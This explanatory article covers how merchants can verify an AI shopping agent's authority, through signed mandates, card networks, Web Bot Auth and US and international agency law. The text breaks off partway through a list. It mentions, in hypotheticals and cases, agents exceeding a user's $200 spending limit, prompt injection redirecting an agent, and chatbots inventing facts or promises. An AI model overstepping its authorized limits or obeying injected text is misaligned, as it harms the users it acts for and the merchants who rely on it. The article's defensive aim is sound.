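# How Counterparties Should Verify What an AI Agent Is Authorized to Do

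## What a counterparty has to find out before dealing with an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm with little supervision. It can search the web, fill in forms, exchange messages with other software and, more recently, buy things. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy one pair of shoes from a particular shop for up to $200, and then leaves. A few minutes later, the shop receives an order for one pair at $180, with a delivery address and a card to charge. The shop has to decide whether to ship the shoes without being able to ask the user.

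The shop is the counterparty, meaning the merchant, service or other agent that deals with the AI agent and has to decide whether to rely on it. A bank is in the same position when an agent applies to open an account, as is a supplier when a buyer's agent negotiates a contract. The agent acts for the user who gave the instruction, and its software is run by the agent provider, a company such as OpenAI or Meta. The shop may not hear directly from either of them.

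What the shop needs to know breaks down into five questions:

1. Is this an AI agent, or a person at a keyboard?
2. Whose agent is it?
3. What may it do?
4. Does this order fit those limits?
5. Do the limits match what the user wanted?

An order can pass one of these and fail the next. The agent may be a real one from a well-known provider and still work for a thief who has the user's card number. It may work for the cardholder, who only let it compare prices. FBT Gibbons, a US law firm, splits an agent's authority into layers: authority to browse, compare, negotiate, spend, accept terms, renew or substitute. The shoe instruction plainly covers spending. It is less clear whether it covers taking brown when black has sold out, or agreeing to a no-returns clause in exchange for a discount, and the user probably never thought about either. (Agency law has its own terms for what the shop is after: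 actual authority, which comes from what the user told or showed the agent, and apparent authority, which comes from what the user's conduct led the shop reasonably to believe.)

Checking an order against the user's limits is often simple arithmetic, but a limit can be ambiguous. Suppose the shoes cost $189 and delivery costs $14, for a total of $203. That order exceeds a $200 limit on the whole charge, but not a $200 limit on the shoes alone. A human assistant would call the user and ask. A shop's software can determine which limit applies only if the user, or the user's agent provider, wrote it down precisely enough.

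A purchase can also fit every limit the user stated and still be unwanted, as when the user needed running shoes and the agent bought a $180 pair of brogues. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports a trial that gives some idea of how common this may be. Visa told 22 personal AI agents to buy a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread preferences or did not know what to ask, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. The figure doesn't show how often agents overspend, and some of the failed trips presumably ended without a purchase, in which case the shop lost at most a sale. Even so, a shop that checked every stated limit perfectly should expect to ship a fair number of unwanted goods.

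### Authenticated delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, define what the far side of such a deal ought to be able to check. In authenticated delegation, a user instructs an AI system to do a task that needs access to tools, the web or a computer, and does so in a way that lets third parties verify three properties:

- (a) the entity they are dealing with is an AI agent;
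- (b) the agent is acting on behalf of a specific human user;
- (c) the agent has the permissions it needs for specific actions.

If all of these hold, the shop knows that an agent placed the order, whom it acted for, and what it may do. The shop still has to check that the order falls within the permission, which is easy when the permission reads "total charge at most $200" and nearly impossible when it reads "something reasonable". The definition doesn't cover what the user wanted, so a permission the user made too broad by mistake still counts as granted.

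Property (b) can also be stronger or weaker. South and colleagues require a cryptographic link between the permission and the user's digital identity, but they allow that identity to be an email account, a more robust digital ID or an account inside an organization. An email account shows only that somebody controls a mailbox. That may be enough for the sale of a $180 pair of shoes, but a bank opening an account would want more. If the user is a firm, a particular person has to grant the permission, and the counterparty may need to know whether that person was entitled to grant it.

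The definition depends on the distinction between authentication, which confirms who someone is, and authorization, which determines what they may do. A shop that has authenticated the shoe-buying agent knows which user it serves but does not yet know about the $200. South and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical medical case. An AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that do not describe its limitations, so the portal treats it as a fully capable physician and opens every record. One of these is a video assessment, which the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone and includes a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks.

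South and colleagues object that existing controls are one-sided. A user can write a budget into the instructions, and an agent provider can block certain websites or actions, but neither step informs the service the agent is dealing with. In the shoe example, the $200 limit may exist only in the user's chat with the agent. If the user has also pasted a card number into that chat, the limit holds only as long as the model behaves reliably and nobody succeeds with a prompt injection, which means planting text in what the agent reads to change what it does. South and colleagues would instead have the user authorize the agent at a service that stores the card securely and can enforce an explicit spending limit.

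A counterparty can learn such limits from a delegated credential, a signed or issued digital token that lets an agent act for a user within stated bounds. For purchases, this credential is often a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay.

### Signatures and hashes

An agent can write "my user allows $2,000" as easily as "my user allows $200", so the shop needs a reason to believe a credential that the agent itself hands over. A digital signature provides one. The signer has a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers, and publishes one while keeping the other private, typically inside a phone or a secure server. Software combines the message with the private key to produce the signature, a short string that is sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made for this exact message with the matching private key. In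 practice, nobody can forge a signature that passes this check without the private key. If someone changes $200 to $2,000 after the signing, the check fails.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. Signing software normally signs the hash of a message because the message may be long. Hashes also let one document refer to another. For example, a permission to pay can contain the hash of the cart it covers, and the shop can check that hash against one it computes from its own copy of the cart.

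A valid signature proves only that whoever controlled the private key signed exactly this text. The shop needs other evidence, such as a bank vouching for the key, to confirm that the key belongs to the user. It also can't tell from the signature whether the user read the text or whether someone else was holding the phone.

### The parties to a card payment

The user has a card from an issuer, the bank that provides the card or account. The merchant, here the shop, has a contract with a processor, a company that handles card payments on its behalf. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the processor and the issuer and sets rules for the other parties.

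When the shoe order comes in, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its processor, which forwards them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is live, that the user has enough money or credit, and that the charge does not look like fraud. Its approval or refusal comes back the same way, normally within seconds, and the money is transferred later.

The card trade calls the issuer's approval of a charge an "authorization", which is confusing because that approval is separate from the user's permission for the agent to buy. In an ordinary card payment, the issuer sees the merchant, the amount and the card. It generally doesn't see the list of items, and it never sees the user's instruction to the agent. An approved charge of $180 is therefore good evidence that the card works, but weak evidence about anything on the shop's list of questions. The user can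 still dispute the payment afterwards, which may lead to a chargeback, a reversal that usually takes the money back from the merchant.

### Why ordinary checkout lacks the answers

Online shops have gone decades without asking most of these questions because they could infer the answers from a click. According to FBT Gibbons, a merchant in conventional e-commerce treats an order as authorized when a logged-in user clicks "buy", since the action, the account and the person are tightly linked. The documentation of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents that Google announced in September 2025, likewise says that payment systems assume a human is directly clicking "buy" on a trusted website. A person who clicks "buy" has picked the shoes and had the chance to see the price and the terms. If she is buying for herself with her own card, she is not acting under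 a separate grant of permission that she could exceed.

An agent can produce the same click with none of this behind it. According to AP2's documentation, merchants and banks then cannot establish whether the user authorized the agent to make this particular purchase, whether the request reflects what the user intended without errors introduced by the model, or who is accountable for a fraudulent or mistaken transaction. The documentation calls the second of these "authenticity", but it is closer to the question of what the user wanted than to authentication in the sense of South and colleagues.

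An account login was never strong proof of who was using it. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, points out that customers who have set up a login don't have to verify anything again, so a retailer assumes that whoever gets into the account is its owner. Painter's company would benefit from more verification, but his description fits any shop that keeps customers logged in with a saved card. Shops could tolerate this assumption when it failed mainly because of theft or borrowed passwords, but with agents it also fails on ordinary orders from honest customers.

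Even a large retailer can have trouble telling whether it is dealing with an agent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US case about an AI shopping agent, Amazon argued that it could not distinguish the agent's activity from a human customer's because the agent did not identify itself. The court issued a preliminary injunction in March 2026. FBT Gibbons reads the decision as holding that a user's permission does not override a merchant's express prohibition. The merchant therefore has to decide for itself whether to admit agents, however good their credentials.

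### How far agents already buy and pay

Agents still account for a very small share of purchases. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times report that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds in the same period a year earlier, so agents account for roughly one dollar in two thousand. Agent orders are growing quickly, however. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which tracks orders across the fraud-prevention company's merchant network, puts agent orders for November 26 to 30 at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. It gives no absolute count, and the 2025 figure was probably tiny.

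For a shop deciding what to check, how agent orders arrive matters more than how fast they are growing. An agent can use a commerce protocol, in which the store gives it a checkout made for agents, or it can fill the cart and complete the forms on the store's normal pages, as a shopper would. On those pages, which are designed for people, the shop learns little about the agent unless the agent identifies itself. In the week of September 7, 2026, 15% of agent orders on Forter's network came through normal pages. By the week of November 23, 80% did. Much of the change seems to come from Muse, an agent that Meta introduced in September and that placed 53% of agent orders on the network in the last week of November. This is one vendor's network, and other merchants may see a different mix. A shop that refused every agent order that came through its normal pages would also lose sales, and agent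 orders on the network averaged $218 this season, compared with $98 for direct purchases.

Some products require the user to approve each payment. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. It is available at first only to US subscribers of the Pro plan. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. A payment token replaces the card number. The user in the shoe example would therefore have to be available to approve the order. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), the company expects users eventually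 to delegate purchases within set parameters such as spending limits, categories or time periods. The shop could then check the order only against those limits, because nobody would have approved the particular pair of shoes.

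## When an agent's act binds the user

Suppose the agent in the shoe example pays $260, although the user told it to spend at most $200. The shop has shipped the shoes, and the user objects that she never agreed to that price. In the United States, whether she owes the money depends mostly on agency law, the common law on when one person's acts bind another. Courts often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement is not a statute, so a state's courts can depart from it. A dispute over the card charge also falls under payment rules such as the federal Regulations E and Z.

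The drafters had human agents in mind, so the tests are easiest to follow if a human assistant buys the shoes first.

### Actual authority

Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal (here, the user) wants the act done. That belief must accord with "the principal's manifestations to the agent", meaning what the principal said or showed. Section 2.02 extends the authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's goal. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, explains that an agent who must drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's account, but an assistant who gets $5 to fetch a coffee probably may not buy a $12,000 espresso machine.

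An assistant who spent $203 on the shoes, delivery included, could argue that the $200 limit applied to the shoes alone. The argument might well succeed, because under § 2.02 an unclear instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean. Nobody could read the instruction as permission to spend $260, so the assistant had no actual authority for that order.

Authority can also cover only part of a deal. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises* (2009), a son signed his mother's nursing home admission papers, including an optional arbitration agreement. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the required papers but not the optional agreement, and that the nursing home had the burden of proving his authority. A shop that offers a buyer's agent an optional service plan at checkout should expect a similar problem, since permission to buy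 a product doesn't obviously include permission to buy a service plan for it.

### Apparent authority

If the assistant lacked actual authority, the shop can still hold the user to the order by showing apparent authority. Under Section 2.03, the shop must have reasonably believed that the assistant had authority, and that belief must be traceable to the principal's manifestations. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) points out that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's.

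Because the belief must trace back to the user's conduct, the agent's claim to be authorized proves nothing. *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states), states that apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". If the assistant tells the shop "she lets me spend $300", the shop can't rely on that statement. It also can't rely on an AI agent typing those words into an order form, or presenting a credential that the agent signed with its own key.

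A mandate that the user signed with her key is her own statement. Linking the agent to her account at the shop also counts as her conduct, as does paying without complaint for several earlier orders that she knew the agent had placed.

A credential that the agent provider writes is less clear-cut. The user picks a few settings in an app, the provider's software turns them into a token, and the shop sees only the token. FBT Gibbons warns that a merchant's case for apparent authority may depend on signals that the platform curated, with nothing directly from the user. The shop could answer that the user chose the provider and let it describe her limits to others. That argument seems right when the token repeats her settings, but it is less certain when a bug in the provider's software has turned a $200 limit into $2,000.

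Apparent authority can bind a user to an act she forbade if the shop had no way to learn of her private instruction. Singapore Law Watch gives the usual justification, which is that if only actual authority counted, counterparties would have to make inquiries before dealing with an agent, and the cost of doing business would rise substantially. Alexi's *Contract formation the principal and the third party* states that "secret instructions to the agent do not alter the reasonableness" of what the third party expects. Apparent authority can even outlast a permission that the user has withdrawn, if the shop hasn't heard about the withdrawal.

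### When the counterparty has to ask

Facts that come to light during a deal can make it unreasonable to keep believing that an agent has authority. According to the Restatement's commentary, an agent lacks apparent authority if the third party has notice of facts that call the authority into question and that would lead a reasonable person to ask the principal first. Lawyers call this a duty of inquiry, although a third party that fails to ask commits no wrong and only loses the right to rely on appearances. In *FDIC v. Providence College* (1997), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that the duty arises when the circumstances are suspicious, the transaction is extraordinary, or its novelty should alert the third party to a danger of fraud.

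A shop that sells $260 shoes every day would have no reason to question an order for one pair. It might question an order for forty pairs in the same size, or a request to send the receipt to an address that isn't on the user's account. If the agent asks whether the shop can split the price into two charges below $200, it has practically disclosed the limit. It is unsettled whether using an AI agent is itself unusual enough to trigger the duty, and a court's answer will probably change as such orders become common.

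The shop also has to check with the user, through a channel the agent did not supply, because the agent's assurance that everything is in order is only another claim by the agent.

### Estoppel, ratification and the agent's warranty

Under § 2.05, estoppel can make the user liable even if she never gave the shop any sign that the assistant had authority. She is liable if she intentionally or carelessly caused the shop to believe it did. She is also liable if she had notice of that belief, and of the risk that others would act on it, and took no reasonable steps to correct it. In either case, the shop must have justifiably changed its position to its detriment. A user who sees a confirmation for $260 on her phone, ignores it and lets the shop stitch her initials into the leather could be liable on this ground.

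Ratification, under § 4.01, is approval after the event. The user can ratify an order in words or by conduct that justifies assuming she consents. The law then treats the order as if she had authorized it from the start, even if the shop should never have accepted it. She has to know the material facts. She also has to accept the whole deal or none of it, so she can't keep the shoes and insist on paying $200. Wearing them for a week after reading the receipt would probably count as ratification.

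The implied warranty of authority, under § 6.10, gives the shop a claim against the assistant. A person who purports to make a contract for somebody else automatically promises that he has the power to do so, as Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*. Ham's *Agent Liability to Third Party* adds that this promise is a ground of liability separate from the contract itself, and that the shop need not prove it relied on the promise. If the promise was false, the assistant owes the shop its loss, including the profit it expected from the sale. The shop has no such claim if it knew that the assistant lacked authority, if the assistant gave notice that he was not promising he had authority, or if the user ratifies the contract.

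An agent who exceeds their authority is also liable to the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent must pay the extra $50. The human assistant in the shoe example would therefore owe the user $60 if the sale stands, or have to cover the shop's loss if it doesn't.

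### Three shops and a $260 order

Whether the shop can collect depends heavily on where the user's limit was recorded. Suppose the assistant carried a signed mandate reading "total charge at most $200", and the shop read it and charged $260 anyway. The shop can't reasonably believe the assistant had authority to exceed the limit. Estoppel fails too, because the shop's reliance was unjustified, and the assistant owes no warranty of authority to a shop that knew the authority was lacking. The shop keeps the sale only if the user ratifies it. It can't claim even $200, because nobody agreed to sell the shoes at that price.

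At the other extreme, the user states the limit only in a private conversation with the assistant. If the shop knows it is dealing with an assistant, and the user has vouched for him in some way, such as by adding him to her account, an ordinary $260 purchase falls within his apparent authority and binds her despite the limit.

With AI agents, however, the shop may not know an agent is involved. Many agents order through a store's normal pages, where they can easily pass for the customer. A shop that mistakes the agent for the user has no belief about anyone's authority, so § 2.03 doesn't quite fit. The nearest rule is § 2.06(2), under which a principal unknown to the third party can't rely on instructions that cut the agent's authority below what the third party would reasonably have assumed if it had known of the principal. That rule applies only by analogy, because here the user's name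 is on the order and the shop doesn't know about the agent. By that analogy, the user owes the $260.

The difficult case is when a mandate limiting the agent's authority arrives with the order and the shop's checkout software discards it unread. Under § 1.04 of the Restatement, a person has notice of a fact if she knows it or has reason to know it, so deliberate ignorance is a weak defense. Section 167 of the older Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958) comes very close to covering this case. If a third party has notice that a document describes the agent's authority and is available for him to inspect, he takes the deal subject to the limits in it, unless the principal misled him. A shop that advertises support for mandates and then ignores what they contain would probably lose under that rule.

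### Does publishing a limit defeat apparent authority?

By the same reasoning, a machine-readable limit defeats apparent authority only when the shop has notice of it. A limit inside the credential the agent hands over should count as notice if the shop accepts that kind of credential, but a limit in a file on the user's own website should not, because no shop has any reason to look there.

Agency law excuses counterparties from investigating every agent because investigating used to take letters, phone calls and time. Software can verify a signature and compare two numbers in well under a second, which removes most of that excuse for a shop that already has the software. But a small shop may support none of the competing formats. If the law treated every shop as knowing every published limit, users could escape liability for their agents' mistakes by posting a notice that few shops could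 read.

A shop that builds a system to read an agent's limits also acquires notice of them, so shops have an incentive to build nothing and keep relying on the agent's apparent authority. This advantage should shrink over time. What counts as reasonable depends partly on what others in the trade do, so once most comparable shops check mandates, a shop that refuses to will have difficulty showing that its belief in the agent's authority was reasonable.

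A published mandate can also bind the user to more than she told the agent it could spend. If she signs a mandate for $300 and privately tells the agent to stop at $200, the shop may rely on the $300, so she should want the mandate to match her instructions closely. The shop also has reason to prefer a detailed mandate, because an order within the spending limit can still exceed the agent's authority. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a recorded permission to spend up to $500 on office supplies, which leaves open whether the agent may change brands, use an unfamiliar merchant or accept a bundled subscription.

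The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* recommends that agent providers evaluate protocols for telling third parties the limits of an agent's authority. Communicating those limits would help both users and shops. Users now lose disputes when the shop could not see the limit, and with such a protocol the shop could see it in many of those cases.

### Software is not a legal person

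An AI agent fits some of these doctrines badly. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship between persons, both of whom must agree to it. Under comment e to § 1.04, a computer program therefore can be neither a principal nor an agent. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the comment's description of programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell reads the Restatement the same way. Under the comment, if a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the consequences for the user are the same as for any other tool that malfunctions.

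The warranty of authority is the rule that most clearly fails when the agent is a program. It lets the shop claim damages from a human assistant who oversteps, but a program can't owe or pay anything. For the same reason, the user can't recover from the program the $60 that a human assistant would have owed her. Actual authority is also hard to apply, because its test depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A court could instead ask how a reasonable person would have understood the user's prompt, but the text doesn't readily support that reading.

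Apparent authority applies more easily to AI agents because it depends on what the user did and what the counterparty believed, not on whether the agent has a mind or assets of its own.

### The agent as the user's tool

US legislators treated software agents as tools long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without review by an individual. Under UETA, an electronic agent has no legal standing of its own. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the act.

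Three of its sections bear on the shoe order:

- Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The shop may prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own.
- Section 10 deals with errors. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must promptly report it, return what she received and not have benefited from it.
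- Section 14 allows contracts between two programs. In the version that the Maine Legislature enacted, a contract may form "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. The same section leaves the terms of the contract to other law.

Section 10 offers the user limited help because it covers mistakes a person makes in dealing with another party's program, and here the user's own program placed the order. The drafters were thinking of a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that has no confirmation page. For other errors, § 10 refers the parties to the general law, including the law of mistake.

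If the law treats an AI agent as only a tool, general contract law can still release the user from an order when the shop saw the limit she had set. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can escape a contract made by mistake if the other side had reason to know of the mistake, provided that the mistake materially affected the deal and the party did not bear the risk of it. The result resembles that of agency law, but the burden of proof is different. In *Koricic*, the nursing home had to prove the son's authority. When the program is a tool, the shop has to prove that the order came from the user's program, and the user then has to prove a mistake that the law excuses. That may be hard if her only evidence is a chat log held by her agent provider.

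### The UNCITRAL model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide that describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

Article 7 sets the rules for attributing the system's output to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the output is attributed to the person who uses the system for the purpose in question. Courts are to identify that person objectively, from factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An unexpected result is not by itself a reason to deny attribution. The $260 order is therefore the user's act, even though she set a $200 limit.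 The guide adds that article 7 does not displace agency law, and that the model law leaves intact any claim the user has against the company that supplied the system.

Article 8 then softens the result. It is optional, because some delegates feared that it would interfere with existing national law on mistake. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the shop may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

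1. The party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Under the guide, a business using an automated system by default bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8 makes an exception for programming errors, transmission errors and interference by third parties, which would presumably include prompt injection. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party, had it known, would have made no contract or only one on fundamentally different terms. A user who set a firm limit of $200 can say a $260 charge fits that description. She would have more trouble if her agent had overspent several times before, since she could then have expected it to do so again.

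The second condition separates the three shops in much the same way as apparent authority does:

| The shop | Human agent under the Restatement | Program as the user's tool | Tool, with article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the $200 limit | User does not owe the price | User owes it unless she proves mistake | Shop cannot rely on the order |
| Received the limit but never read it | User probably does not owe the price | User owes it unless she proves the shop had reason to know of the mistake | Shop probably cannot rely on the order |
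| Could not see the limit | User owes the price if she vouched for the agent | User owes the price | User owes the price |

The table assumes that the user could not have expected the overspending and did not ratify it. The guide also disclaims any effect on the burden of proof, so article 8 does not settle who must prove what the shop should have known.

### What courts have decided

No ruling discussed here decides whether a consumer must pay for an AI agent's purchase that exceeds her spending limit. The rulings address related questions, and it is easy to read too much into them.

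In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page containing that policy. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives" (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*). The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this defense and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, so it did not have to decide whether the chatbot was an agent or had apparent authority.

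The tribunal also did not expect the passenger to check one part of the airline's website against another. This gives some support to a counterparty that did not check an agent's authority, but a merchant holding a mandate has less excuse than a grieving customer reading an airline's own site.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when programs make the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own oversight cut its pricing program off from market data. B2C2's trading program then sold ether at about 250 times the going rate, without any human decision. Quoine reversed the trades, pleading mistake, and B2C2 sued. The majority reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trade.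 B2C2's programmer had not set his prices knowing that somebody would accept them by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for canceling them. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

If courts extend the reasoning from mistake to authority, either approach would count against the shop that discards mandates unread. Its programmer knew that mandates state limits and chose to ignore them, and a reasonable shopkeeper who read this one would have seen the problem. *Quoine* offers less guidance on the buyer's side, because an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same input.

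Two rulings from 2026 confirm that courts do not regard AI systems as persons. In January, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim by a user, surnamed Liang, against the developer of a chatbot that had invented a university campus. The chatbot had promised compensation if it was wrong, in the amount of ¥100,000 according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI Hallucination Case*. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that the AI could not make legally binding expressions of intent on its own, and that the developer had not authorized it to express intent on the company's behalf. The chatbot's promise therefore bound nobody. This is compatible with *Moffatt*, in which the airline was held liable for its chatbot's statement, because the airline had provided its chatbot to explain its own fares, while Liang was asking a general-purpose system about a university.

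On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated a lower court's March injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The federal anti-hacking statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court held that Perplexity's shopping assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). *Tool or Intruder* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) stresses that the holding depended on the product's design, in which the user's own browser communicated with Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The court expressly declined to establish a legal regime for AI agents. It also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, so a merchant can still try to exclude agents by contract.

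### Whether to apply agency law at all

Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents because it controls human agents through penalties, which do nothing to software. They also worry that treating software like a human representative helps those who want to argue that it is conscious or generally intelligent. They would instead use agency law to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, then have engineers build systems that do both. One of their main tools is the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a server accepts from other programs. If the only way to pay is through a server that rejects charges above $200, the agent can't spend $260, so nobody needs to litigate over it. This works well when the server that takes the payment enforces the limit, but it does little when an agent types a card number into an ordinary checkout page.

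Other scholars want to keep the doctrines. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that authority is a fairer test than a strict tool rule, under which the user is responsible for everything her program does, however erratic. For the reverse case of a shop's own chatbot, *The Bot Gave Away the Store* would apply the apparent authority test, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do.

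The objections about penalties and consent are convincing when applied to the relationship between the user and the agent, but the shop's question concerns its own relationship with the user. A court doesn't have to treat the program as anyone's agent to ask whether the user's conduct gave the shop reason to believe that she had approved the order. Article 8 of the model law sets a very similar test.

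Wu would keep more of agency law by treating the provider, rather than its code, as the agent that can hold delegated authority and exceed it. Wu makes this argument about access to websites, but it would matter for purchases too. If the provider purports to contract on the user's behalf, the shop might have a warranty claim against a company that can pay.

A provider can try to avoid liability in several ways. Agency requires the agent's consent, and *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (Stanford Law School, 2025) advises providers to think carefully about whether they serve as their customers' legal agents, because legal agents owe fiduciary duties. A provider can also avoid the warranty by telling the shop that it gives none. Many providers are likely to use contract terms to make the user responsible, although the Future of Privacy Forum reports doubts about whether courts would enforce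 terms that shift all responsibility. None of the rulings above holds a provider liable to a shop for an agent's overspending. For now, a shop that accepts the $260 order should assume that it can recover the money only from the user, if at all.

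## Recognising the agent and the user behind it

If a shop can recover the price only from the user, it needs to know who the user is. It also needs to know whether an agent placed the order, because a shop that mistakes the agent for the customer has no reason to check for limits on the agent's authority.

Browsers and agents send requests to a website, for instance to load a page or submit an order. Each request normally includes a User-Agent line that names the sender's software, but any program can put any name there. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, add that even an honest agent may give another program's name. An agent that works through Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

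They also criticise the usual alternatives. A site can keep a list of the internet addresses a provider uses, but many agents run on rented cloud machines whose addresses belong to the cloud company. A provider and a site can share a secret, but then every provider would need an arrangement with every site.

### How a signed request works

Meunier, of the internet company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, propose that agents sign their requests. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, uses HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a 2024 standard for signing parts of a web request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the protocol on September 1, 2026. It is still a draft and may change.

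For the shoe order, the process would go like this:

1. The agent provider creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory, a small file on its own website.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software selects the parts to sign, which must include the shop's domain and the address of the directory. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key, then signs the resulting text with the private key.
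3. The shop's server reads the directory address in the request and fetches the public key, unless it has a copy from an earlier visit.
4. The server rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
5. The server checks that the signature has not expired. It can also require a one-time value, called a nonce, and reject any value it has seen before.

A small shop can leave the last three steps to a company that filters its traffic.

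The fifth step guards against someone copying and reusing a valid signature. The draft permits a signature that covers only the shop's domain and the directory address, which makes it valid for any page on that domain and any content until it expires. Someone who copied it from the agent's request to view the shoes could attach it to an order for forty pairs. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of at most 24 hours, which is a long time for a purchase. An agent can narrow the signature by also covering the type of request, the page and a hash of the content. The draft requires none of these, partly because most automated traffic only fetches pages. A shop should require all three before it accepts an order.

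A shop should probably require a nonce too. In a June version of the draft, Meunier and Major told agents to include one, preferably 64 random bytes long. The September version drops that instruction and refers readers to RFC 9421, so a shop that wants a nonce has to request it and keep a record of the ones it has seen.

Encryption prevents most outsiders from copying a signature in transit, but any company that relays the shop's traffic can read it. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that he and a colleague feared RFC 9421 might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would not work on any other connection.

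A check can also be inconclusive, for example when the provider's directory is offline. The June draft advises sites to record such a request as "unverified", separately from "verified" and "invalid", and to handle it with the methods they already use for automated traffic. For a shop, that usually means fraud scoring.

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that someone holding a key published at the provider's address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. It doesn't identify the user either. The June draft prohibits tying a signing key to a particular person, so that sites can't use keys to track people. A provider with a million users could sign all their orders with one key.

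The signature lets the shop recognize the same agent on its next visit, so the shop can keep a history for each agent, including how many of its orders ended in disputes.

### What the card networks add

The shop can find out whose agent it is dealing with from the user's account login, which has the weaknesses described earlier, or from information provided by a card network.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, an agent must first pass Visa's vetting, after which it receives its own signing key. It can then send a shop three things:

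- **An agent-recognition signature.** It marks the agent as trusted and indicates whether it has come to browse or to pay. The shop checks it much as it would a Web Bot Auth signature, by rebuilding the signed text and applying the agent's public key, as Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* explain.
- **A consumer-identity object.** It indicates whether the user already has an account with the shop or has dealt with it before.
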